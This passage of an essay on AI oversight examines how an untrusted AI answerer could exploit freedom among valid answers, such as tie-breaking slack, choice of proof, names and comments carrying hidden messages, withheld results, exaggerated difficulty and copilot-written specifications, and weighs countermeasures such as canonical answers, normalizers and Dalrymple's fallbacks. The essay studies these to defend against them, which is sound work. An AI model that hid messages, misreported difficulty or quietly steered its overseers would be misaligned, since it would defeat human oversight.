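One way to choose among good answers is to rank several goals. The asker could require the lowest cost, then the lowest emissions among the cheapest plans, and then the fewest suppliers. After each step, the program adds the result as a constraint on the next.

A second objective can use up slack as well as break ties. Suppose the asker allows a cost of 100.1 in the 100-part plan but wants the lowest emissions within that budget. If each alternative saves a different amount of emissions, the only valid plan uses the ten alternatives that save the most. The 44 bits of freedom disappear, even though the slack on cost is unchanged. Some of that freedom returns if the asker also tolerates small errors in the emissions total.

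The answerer's power passes to whoever writes the list of tie-breaking goals. The order of the goals matters, since putting suppliers before emissions could change the whole plan. The list can only include goals that somebody can state precisely, so a consideration that nobody has formalized can't break a tie. Each goal also needs its own search and proof of optimality. In Neumann and Brown's main experiment, a single search took 6.5 hours on average.

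In machine learning, the second goal is often fairness. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, argue that developers should deliberately look for the fairest of the equally accurate models instead of taking an arbitrary one. Developers then have to choose a measure of fairness, and different measures can favor different models.

### A small random change to the objective

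An asker can also break ties by adding small random costs after the question is final. Suppose both options in each of the 100 parts cost 1.00, and the asker adds a random multiple of 10^-12, up to 0.0001, to the cost of each option. The two options in a part then have a one in 100 million chance of tying, so the chance of a tie in any of the 100 parts is at most one in a million. Even summed over all 100 parts, the additions are too small to outweigh a real price difference of 0.01. The isolation lemma gives a similar guarantee against ties when the parts depend on one another.

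But the best plan may now beat the next best by only 10^-12 on a total of 100. The checker must accept only the exact optimum, because any ordinary tolerance would let the answerer ignore the random costs.

Larger random costs can work with some slack, but they make the plan more expensive. Suppose the prices are again 1.00 and 1.01, and the asker flips a coin for each part to add a surcharge of 0.10 to one of the two options. The best plan avoids every surcharge, so it uses the more expensive option in about half the parts and costs about 100.5. A slack of 0.1 percent on the total with surcharges now allows at most one departure from this plan, and only in a part where the plan uses the more expensive option. That leaves about 51 valid plans, or 5.7 bits instead of 44, at an extra real cost of about 0.5 percent.

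Choosing at random among the answers that pass takes the choice away from the answerer, provided that nobody can redraw the random numbers until they get a result they like. A public source of randomness such as drand makes redrawing harder if the asker says in advance which future draw will be used.

### A penalty that favors one answer

If amounts can vary continuously, a strictly convex penalty can make the best answer unique without randomness. In the earlier linear programming example, any purchase of 10 units with 2 to 8 from firm A and the rest from firm B is optimal. Now suppose the score is

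a + b − 0.001 × (a² + b²),

where a and b are the amounts bought. The squares favor an even split, and the only best answer is 5 units from each firm.

Whoever designs the penalty decides where the answer falls. If the penalty counts b² four times as heavily as a², the best answer becomes 8 units from A and 2 from B. Both formulas look like technical details, so a designer with a stake in A might get the second one approved without much scrutiny.

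A weak penalty does little if the asker also allows slack. Moving t units from one firm to the other lowers the score by only 0.002 × t². With a slack of 0.1 percent, anywhere from about 2.8 to 7.2 of the 10 units can therefore come from A, which is most of the original range. Because the loss grows with the square of t, reducing the slack a hundredfold narrows the range only tenfold. A stronger penalty would narrow it more, but might also sacrifice something the asker wants.

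The method can fail when choices are all or nothing. Squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it, so a penalty that treats the five mid-priced generators alike leaves their five schedules tied. The method also doesn't guarantee a unique neural network, because a network's error isn't a convex function of its weights.

### A rule published beforehand

A tie-breaking rule can be as simple as choosing the generator with the lowest registration number. If the operator publishes the rule before the offers arrive, an answerer can't invent one to suit its favorite. But the same generator would win every tie it is in, so the author of the rule has great influence. Participants can also adapt to a known rule, for example by registering early or shading an offer to create a tie they will win.

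A lottery treats identical participants alike, but choosing a model at random isn't the same as choosing people at random. In a healthcare example, Jain and colleagues found that the equally good models they sampled missed many of the equally good ways to allocate places. Some qualified people may be rated risky by every model, so they would lose whichever model the lottery picked.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns them, on the principle that doubt should benefit the defendant. They compared this rule with other methods, including combining the models and picking one at random, and it had the highest balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people who return to prison and the accuracy for those who don't. The rule wrongly flagged 27.8 percent of people who did not return, compared with 43.0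 percent for single models chosen only for accuracy, but it missed 31.1 percent of those who did return, compared with 17.0 percent for the single models.

Whoever assembles the models keeps some power under this rule, because adding a lenient model can lower scores but never raise them. The rule must therefore also specify how developers will generate the models and when they will stop.

Some proposals let people decide the disputed cases instead. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest automating only the diagnoses on which the models agree and sending the others to experts. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that when similarly accurate models disagree about an individual, the organization using a model should be told, so that it can judge whether to rely on the model's output. In those cases, the choice passes from the answerer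 to the expert or the organization.

### What does it cost to prove that a plan is the best?

Checking a plan's cost is easy, but proving that no cheaper plan exists can be very hard. In the 100-part example, the checker can compare the two prices in each part. In unit commitment, generators must jointly meet demand, so the solver has to rule out whole combinations. It raises a proven lower bound on the cost while looking for cheaper schedules, and it proves a schedule optimal when that schedule's cost equals the bound.

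Sioshansi and colleagues reported that operators in 2008 couldn't finish this process in the time the market allowed. Eldridge and colleagues later gave a solver 1,000 seconds per test case. It proved an optimum in all four cases with about 1,000 generators but in none of the 12 cases with only 96, which ended with optimality gaps of 0.014 to 0.061 percent. The smaller system contains many identical generators, which may explain the difference, since a solver can spend time needlessly ruling out equivalent schedules. A rule that orders identical generators can make the proof easier as well as break ties.

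Singh and Castillo's solver had four hours for each of ten runs and never proved that it had found the most accurate scoring rule. Most of the improvement came in the first 30 minutes. An asker who stops then loses little accuracy, but the result can depend on where the search started.

An untrusted answerer might also exaggerate how hard the problem is. Suppose it can prove that no plan costs less than 100, but submits a proof only for 99.9 along with a plan that costs 100.1. If the asker accepts the 0.2 percent gap because the problem seems hard, the answerer has created its own slack. The asker should therefore fix the slack in advance and not widen it when the answerer falls short, for the same reason that Fischer warned against relaxing a hash constraint.

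Consulting several AIs can help here too. The checker can verify plans and bounds separately, so the asker can keep the cheapest plan and the highest proven bound even if they come from different AIs.

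## Can a formally verified answer still influence the people who read it?

A program can check the proof that a plan is the cheapest, so no person needs to read it. But mathematicians read proofs to learn from them. A theorem can have many valid proofs, and an answerer that chooses among them also chooses what its readers see, even when the theorem is fixed.

### What does Lean certify?

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a term, an expression built from definitions and earlier theorems. The kernel accepts the proof if the term has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a function returns a number and not text. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, gives the example "if p is true, then if q is true, p is true". Its proof is a function that takes evidence for p and evidence for q and returns the evidence for p. The kernel would reject a function that returned the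 evidence for q, because that function would have the wrong type.

Lean's kernel does not process comments, and it treats names only as labels. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. A user can also redefine the whole numbers so that a statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else. An expert therefore has to confirm what the statement means, unless it is one of the famous statements that Mathlib's maintainers have already vetted.

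Lean's reference manual separates honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. The asker writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data. Comparator then checks this data with the kernel outside the sandbox and confirms that the proved statement matches the asker's. The manual notes that the trusted file itself could still contain a mistake or be misleading.

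Some statements are too long to vet easily. Xena describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the catalogue's 26 exceptional groups.

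The Riemann hypothesis was easier, because Mathlib already contained the statement. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found the proof with Claude, released it in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, two independent tools had matched the statement to Mathlib's, and several checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) lists 175,187 modules in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, all of which compiled, and reports that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

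Claude also helped with the checking. According to de Moura, Claude wrote the con-leche checker and the proof of its consistency, under heavy human supervision. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But the verdict doesn't depend on Claude alone, since Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and checkers written by others also accepted the Riemann proof.

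### Why the logic ignores how a statement was proved

Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a principle called proof irrelevance. If a and b are both true, one proof of "a or b" can use a and another can use b. If a Lean function could return 0 for the first proof and 1 for the second, 0 would equal 1, because equal inputs must give equal outputs. Lean's rules therefore don't allow a function to return data that depends on which proof it received.

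This protection covers only the proof. The simplest way to prove "there is a plan that costs at most 100" is to give one, but no later function can extract the plan from that proof. To use the plan, the asker has to request it as data, along with a proof that it meets the limit. Lean treats different proofs about the same plan as equal, but it treats two different plans as different answers, so the answerer can still choose which plan to give.

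According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic and OpenAI released Lean-verified proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. If both prove the same formal statement, a later Lean theorem can use either one with the same result. But a researcher who hopes to move on to P versus NP has good reason to care which ideas each proof contains. People also see the names, comments, order of the lemmas (intermediate results) and any accompanying paper, and they may remember what they read.

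### Messages in names, comments and prose

A long proof can contain a long hidden message. If each of 17 million lines gave the answerer one two-way choice, such as between two names for a variable, the choices could encode about two megabytes. Hidden messages in AI-written proofs are still conjecture, as are AIs that cheat Lean unprompted. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless asked to.

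In one documented case, a person shaped the text around a valid proof for their own amusement, which had no effect on Lean's verification of the proof. Alpöge first explained the lack of a readable paper by saying that it would run to over 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted to inflating the length because big numbers are funny. The actual figure was about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge bet that most of the material would prove unnecessary.

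In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to persuade them against it, while a control group discussed something unrelated. The discussions reduced belief in the theory by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true and one as misleading. A checker that allowed only true statements would have blocked almost none of this persuasion.

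Conversation seems to make models more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions about three points (about 40 percent) further on a 100-point scale than reading a 200-word message from it. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a truth check would make the models somewhat less persuasive.

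An AI can also be more persuasive when it knows about its reader. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 received a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent moved toward its position were 81 percent higher than with a human debater. Without these details, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Someone asking an AI for a proof can guard against this kind of influence by not telling it who will read the proof.

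A proof is fixed text, so the 200-word messages are the closest comparison. But those messages argued openly for a position, and none of the three experiments tested whether an AI could change a mathematician's mind about something else while explaining a lemma.

### What a proof teaches

A proof can also influence readers through its mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) single out two AI results that contributed to understanding and that other mathematicians then built on: OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. This teaching effect is well documented, but its use for a hidden purpose is conjecture.

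Influence through the choice of a valid proof would be hard to detect. Suppose a theorem has two valid proofs, and one introduces a technique that also helps to break a common type of encryption. An answerer trying to weaken encryption could submit that proof, and everything its readers learned would be true. Removing comments from the proof wouldn't prevent this, because the technique is part of the argument itself.

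Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, limits this kind of influence for other reasons. The Next Web reports that he generally avoids reading AI-generated text. In the fuller statement quoted by the University of Edinburgh, he compares mathematical ideas to children, who must be nurtured over years and whom he would not want AI to educate.

Readers have learned little from the Riemann proof so far because hardly anyone can follow it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

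### Which results arrive

An answerer that works on many problems can also choose which results to deliver, even if each has only one possible proof. It could shift the attention of a whole profession by solving the problems in one field and claiming to be stuck on those in another.

An AI can return something other than what people requested. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but unintentionally produced a result on the zeros of the zeta function. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the result and worked out how it related to earlier research. Nothing suggests that Claude was withholding a proof. The idea that an AI might strategically withhold results is a conjecture that is hard to test.

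### Trust in the unchecked part

OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. The company has since withdrawn three, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Xena warns against concluding that the papers with Lean code must be correct, because in about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, or 13 percent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

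One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, and it warned in its notes on the release that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues". But labels can obscure which results have Lean proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* gives a "Lean" badge to whole families of related papers. Several papers on the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximation, share one badge, which doesn't indicate which theorems the code proves.

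Avigad and colleagues also found that many of the written proofs diverge from their Lean versions "in subtle or significant ways", so there is plenty of unchecked text next to checked code. These counts don't show how many readers trust that text too much. An answerer that wanted to exploit such trust could prove a modest lemma in Lean and put its real message in the introduction.

The Riemann release left less room for this kind of influence. Alpöge published the code without a paper to explain it, so readers could understand very little of it, even though they could trust nearly all of it.

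### Releasing only the verdict

The asker can block most of these routes by choosing the statement and releasing only the verdict, "proved". However, an answerer that works on many questions can still choose which ones to settle.

How much the asker loses by getting only a verdict depends on why they wanted the proof. Mathematicians have derived many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the verdict alone is enough to make those theorems unconditional. An engineer who needs to know that a program meets its specification may not care how the proof works either. But for Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody seriously doubted, Avigad and colleagues argue that a formal proof is valuable only for what people can do with it beyond confirming that the theorem is true.

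Secrecy also makes it harder to catch a faulty checker. Dozens of people could recheck the Riemann proof because Alpöge had published it. If an asker hides a proof, everyone else has to trust the asker's checker or set up something more elaborate, such as a zero-knowledge proof.

The strongest objection to secrecy comes from *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), which is not about secrecy. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners published it in September 2026, and it gathered over 7,000 signatures within a week. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding. Traditionally, mathematicians spend years discussing and simplifying a new solution until students can learn it from a textbook. The medalists warn that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy fertile ground, and a filter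 that releases only "proved" would produce such statements.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be shareable and intelligible, and must give people insight. By that definition, a hidden term that passes the kernel is not a proof, even if its conclusion is certain.

### Rewriting the proof

A normalizer that deletes comments and renames lemmas would remove messages in the wording without hiding the whole proof. It would keep the method and the choice of lemmas, but make the code harder for people to read.

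A trusted program could go further by deleting every lemma that the conclusion doesn't need and proving the rest itself. If it succeeded, only the statements of the remaining lemmas would come from the answerer. The new proof might be far shorter, but it would still follow the answerer's outline, and the program usually couldn't show that no shorter proof exists.

People have already done similar work by hand. Lean (2026) recounts in a slide presentation how Johan Commelin led a team that verified a difficult proof by Scholze and simplified it "without fully understanding the proof", with Lean as a guide. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on sphere packing in higher dimensions. Avigad and colleagues report that the team already working on the eight-dimensional case found it easier to write its own code from scratch than to clean up the AI's. That team also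 used AI, so even the new version may contain choices an AI made. Doing the same for 17 million lines would be a much larger job.

### Letting people write the explanation

A few mathematicians could instead study the AI's proof and write an account of it for everyone else. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao argued that mathematics should put less emphasis on being first to prove a result and more on "proof digestion", which includes exposition and refereeing. Tao especially values "canonicalization", in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematicians decide which proof is canonical by judging which is best, so the answerer doesn't choose it.

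This protects most readers from the AI's wording, but not the people who digest the original for them. Those people have to read it closely, so they are fully exposed to anything in it designed to influence them. They also decide which ideas to pass on, which gives them some of the power the answerer had.

Several groups working separately would reduce both problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects something like this. Nguyen agrees with the medalists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that some human proofs are already too long for one person to absorb. It may take "a village of mathematicians", Nguyen writes, to interpret what an AI produces.

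Releasing only the verdict is safer when people just need to rely on a result. If they want to understand it, somebody has to read the proof, and separate human accounts preserve far more of the proof's value than secrecy does. The Riemann proof still needs such an account, and whoever writes it will have to start from the lemmas in Alpöge and Claude's code.

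## What is lost when design and planning questions must have canonical answers?

Someone who distrusts an AI's proof can discard it and keep the theorem, but they can't discard a design, because the design is what they need. They can still demand a canonical design, but this may take more computing time, lower the design's quality, reduce variety, and require them to write down every preference.

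Protein design shows how large these losses can be. Suppose someone asks for a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target. Engineered immune cells can use binders to find cancer cells, for example.

### How many designs pass?

A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 standard kinds, so designers write it as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. *Artificial initiation codons and engineered initiator tRNAs enable N-terminal noncanonical amino acid* describes an experiment in which a program named BindCraft searched for proteins 40 to 140 amino acids long that bind to the human protein Brd4. There are about 1.5 × 10^182 strings of those lengths, and specifying one takes 605 bits.

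The checker is a set of computer tests. A program such as AlphaFold predicts how a candidate binder will fold and where it will sit on the target, and the binder passes if the prediction scores well enough. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, BindCraft's default tests include a confidence score above 0.5 and a predicted error below 10.85 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) in the relative positions of binder and target.

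*ODesign* (2025) applied similar tests to 11 targets and reported how many designs passed, on average, in one day of computing on a single graphics processor:

| Design program | Passing designs per target | Freedom to pick one |
|---|---|---|
| ODesign | 2,672 | 11.4 bits |
| RFDiffusion | 555 | 9.1 bits |
| BoltzDesign1 | 61 | 5.9 bits |
| BindCraft | 22 | 4.5 bits |

Longer searches find more designs that pass. For a target on blood cancer cells, *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimeric antigen receptors* reports between 1,000 and 2,000 BindCraft designs that passed the default tests.

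Nobody knows how many valid designs the programs missed, but the number must be enormous. BindCraft redesigns the parts of a binder that don't touch the target. If 50 positions in those parts each had two acceptable amino acids, one design would become 2^50, or about 10^15, valid designs.

A normalizer can't merge these designs, because a change far from the target can affect whether the protein dissolves or clumps and how much it costs to make. An answerer with a stake in one manufacturer could favor designs that only that firm can make cheaply, and all of them would pass.

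### The first protein in the dictionary

Suppose the asker ranks designs by length, then alphabetically. The letter A stands for alanine, so the first string on the list is 40 alanines in a row. That string probably won't pass, but the first one that does will have as many alanines at the front as the tests allow. Long runs of alanine can make proteins clump together. The shortest designs also have the least surface for binding the target.

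Choosing the alphabetically first passing sequence also tends to select designs for which the tests are unreliable. Prediction programs are trained mostly on natural proteins, few of which start with a long run of one amino acid. Ranking the sequences at random would remove the preference for alanine (A), but the asker would then get a typical passing design instead of the best one available.

Programs have the same problem. The shortest program that meets a specification is often slow and hard to read, because faster methods and clear names usually take more characters.

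Proving by brute force that a protein is the first valid one in the list is hopeless. There are about 10^52 strings of 40 amino acids. Even if the first valid one were only a trillionth of the way down the list, the asker would have to rule out about 10^40 earlier strings, which would take more than 10^20 years at a trillion tests a second. A shorter proof would have to show that a large neural network gives every earlier string a failing score, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The asker would also have to make the network's results exactly repeatable, since a design close to the passing score might pass on one computer and fail on another.

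It takes much less computing time to run a published design program on a numbered list of seeds and take the first design that passes. At the rates in the table, this would take about half a minute per target with ODesign and about an hour with BindCraft. But the design comes from the published program, so the asker gives up anything better that the untrusted AI might have found.

### One design when the laboratory needs fourteen

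A protein that passes the computer tests may still fail to bind, so *ProtDBench* (2026) compares such tests with laboratory results. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association Revealed by De Novo SARS-CoV‑2* reports that fewer than 1 percent of designs made with older methods worked, and fewer than 0.01 percent for some targets. BindCraft's developers report success rates of 10 to 100 percent, depending on the target, according to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*.

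In the Brd4 experiment, BindCraft produced 40 designs, and the researchers picked 14 with varied sequences to test in the laboratory. If each design has a 10 percent chance of success, testing a single canonical design would fail 90 percent of the time. Testing 14 would give a 77 percent chance of at least one success, provided the designs succeed or fail independently.

If an untrusted answerer made that pick, it could choose among 23 billion sets of 14, which is 34 bits of freedom. The asker could avoid this by making the list canonical too. A good rule takes the first valid design in alphabetical order, then the first one that differs from it in at least half its positions, and so on. This is better than taking the first 14 valid designs, because neighbors in alphabetical order are likely to differ by only an amino acid or two and would tend to fail together. Each step needs its own search,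 and its own proof if the asker doesn't trust the searcher.

Designers also have to trade variety against reliability. *SeedProteo* (2025) offers one mode that favors stable structures and typically yields more passing designs, and another that favors complex shapes and yields slightly fewer. The second mode produced the largest number of structurally distinct groups of successful designs for 8 of 10 targets. In *CODesign* (2026), a rival method, PXDesign, had the highest share of designs that folded as intended after another program redesigned their sequences, but its designs were substantially less varied and novel. A canonical rule has to fix this trade-off before the asker has any laboratory results.

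### Writing down every preference

An asker who dislikes arbitrary rules can instead describe the ideal design in enough detail that only one design fits. The description soon has to cover more than binding. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) also scores binders on solubility, which a drug needs, and on how closely their sequences resemble natural ones. The study of SARS-CoV-2 binders found a trade-off between attaching to the target and sticking to other copies of the same binder.

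The asker therefore has to say how much each property counts relative to the others. Suppose design X scores 9 for binding and 4 for stickiness, while Y scores 7 and 1. If the rule subtracts w times the stickiness from the binding score, X gets 9 − 4w and Y gets 7 − w, so X wins only if w is below two-thirds. Few people could say whether their own w is 0.6 or 0.7.

Even a patient asker will run out of preferences before narrowing the valid designs to one. If each new requirement rules out half of the remaining designs, reducing 2^50 designs to one takes 50 requirements. Scoring the designs to many decimal places can single one out faster, but the winner may then depend on a meaningless difference in the sixth decimal place, in which case the asker is again using an arbitrary rule.

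### Does a fuller specification remove influence or move it?

Whoever sets w in this example chooses between X and Y, and whoever sets the pass marks has similar power. Published limits on similar measures of predicted error vary. *ODesign* sets the limit at 10.85 ångströms, the solubility study at 10 and *CODesign* at 7, so a design with an error of 8 would meet the first two limits and miss the third. If a specification involves ten such decisions with four defensible settings each, its writer can choose from about a million specifications, as many as the procedures available to the saboteur of elliptic-curve standards. The writer could generate designs first, pick a favorite, and then look for settings that make it win.

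On the other hand, people can read and dispute a specification, whereas they usually can't see an answerer's reasons for picking one valid design. An asker can reuse the same specification for many targets, which makes it harder to tailor to one of them. Critics can also test it by looking for a terrible design that passes or a good one that fails.

The question becomes harder when AI helps write the specifications. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI that aims to give AI outputs mathematical guarantees. In the programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) expected AI "copilots" to write specifications and models of the world with human experts, who would supervise. A copilot that shared the answerer's aims could leave out a requirement and let the answerer exploit the gap, and the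 experts might approve every line without noticing the omission.

A copilot could also affect what the experts want. David Dalrymple (davidad) has warned on a discussion forum that language models can shape their users' beliefs and values through positive reinforcement. A specification written after months of conversation with a copilot might accurately record preferences that the copilot had helped to form.

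Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, accepts in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the plan, that specifications become critical as proof-writing scales up, because the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It is also funding research on how the people affected can take part in choosing acceptable risks. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers objections including the claim that nobody can write good enough safety specifications.

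I think a fuller specification is still an improvement, because it replaces a hidden choice among 10^15 designs with a visible choice among perhaps a million texts. It helps most if the asker fixes the text before anyone has searched for designs. But a very capable copilot might predict which design a draft would select, so the asker shouldn't use fine details to single out one design. It would be safer to specify only what matters and choose among the remaining designs by public random draw, though the asker would still need a trusted way to sample them.

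### Dalrymple's ladder of fallbacks

*proveably safe self driving cars* proposed putting a simple, provably correct program between an unsafe AI and the car's controls. In September 2024, commenters on the post discussed AIs that hide messages in permitted output. One said that such a gatekeeper would have to limit the number of bits it couldn't account for. The post's author partly disagreed, arguing that a gatekeeper should be able to detect any message that an outside system could read. But that argument fails if the outside system has a secret key that the gatekeeper lacks.

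Dalrymple replied with a series of fallbacks, starting with the easiest case. If the output is provably the only one that meets the specification, it cannot carry a hidden message. If valid outputs differ only in form, such as the order of a list, a normalizer can convert them all to one version.

If normalization is too hard, Dalrymple would keep the output inside the box and let users only ask questions about it, such as what action to take next. The user has to prove that each question would have the same answer for every equivalent output. If the hidden output is a list of roads in no particular order, users can ask "Is there a road from A to B?" but not "Which road is first on the list?" This suits a controller that issues one command at a time, but not a protein, because the laboratory needs the whole sequence to make it.

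Most real problems have many valid strategies that behave differently, so hiding the text isn't enough. The next fallback is to prove an upper limit on how many distinct behaviors the specification allows. Dalrymple wanted to keep the resulting channel very small and suggested that two bits a day might be acceptable. That allows four distinguishable behaviors a day and adds up to 730 bits a year, enough for about 91 letters. One day of ODesign's output for a single target, at 11.4 bits, would use nearly six days' allowance. The limit restricts how much information can be sent, but one of the four behaviors could still be dangerous.

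Often the specification will allow far too many behaviors for such a cap. Dalrymple's last fallback is entropy regularization. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, in bits, and regularization rewards the AI during training for keeping its choices unpredictable. If training maximizes the average score plus λ times the entropy, the best policy gives each output y a probability proportional to

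2^(score(y)/λ).

Outputs with equal scores are then equally likely, so the AI can't favor one of them. How much quality is lost depends on λ. A design that scores 0.9 is 1,024 times as likely as one that scores 0.8 when λ is 0.01, but only twice as likely when λ is 0.1.

Dalrymple suggested using GFlowNets for this, which are neural networks that build an object step by step and learn to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. The random numbers would come from a certified source so the AI couldn't pick them. Dalrymple hoped to prove a limit on the KL divergence between the AI's observable behavior and the average of all correct behaviors. This would limit how much information the AI could send by favoring some behaviors over others, but Dalrymple had not worked out all the details. Because KL divergence is an average, the limit would do less to prevent rare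 harm than to block messages.

According to another comment in the thread, forcing the leak to zero would probably take too much computing time. Such methods usually multiply the running time by roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted leak, and this grows without limit as ε approaches zero. By the comment's estimate, the method might in practice limit the leak to about a bit per sentence. A thousand sentences could then leak about a thousand bits, which is 500 days' allowance at two bits a day. On this estimate, the method could guarantee that an AI hasn't smuggled out a gigabyte, but it couldn't rule out a short message.

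Training can also penalize complicated outputs, which leaves less room for messages in irrelevant details. One critic objected that an AI can manipulate people by leaving things out, which adds no complexity, and expected such penalties to remove helpful details along with harmful ones. An AI needs some freedom to think of useful things that nobody requested.

### What became of uniqueness in Safeguarded AI?

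Safeguarded AI once included the strictest of these requirements, proof that a solution is unique. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals published that April, contains a diagram of a powerful AI working inside a secure box. The caption says that the AI would supply proof certificates for the "correctness and uniqueness of the solution". The call offered one organization £18 million to develop the machine learning, but none of its four technical objectives, which cover modeling, reasoning, verification and training, mentions uniqueness.

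ARIA never made that award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier AI had improved so fast that specialized systems were no longer the best investment. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the money to tools for writing and checking specifications and proofs. Ammann's 2026 plan doesn't mention uniqueness or explain how to choose among valid outputs.

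The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where proofs are already practical. ARIA's *safeguarded ai cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) seeks proof that a system's behavior is "confined to its specification". In the round that opened in September 2026, teams use AI to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and a separate team attacks the result (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*). A successful attack could reveal a requirement missing from the specification, but it is less likely to reveal that an AI chose one secure program over another for its own reasons.

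The AI Security Institute, another British government body, has taken up part of the question. Its research agenda, *Information Theory and Cryptography*, invites mathematicians to prove whether models can hide information in their outputs and how much of it anyone could detect. Dalrymple's last two fallbacks depend on limits of this kind.
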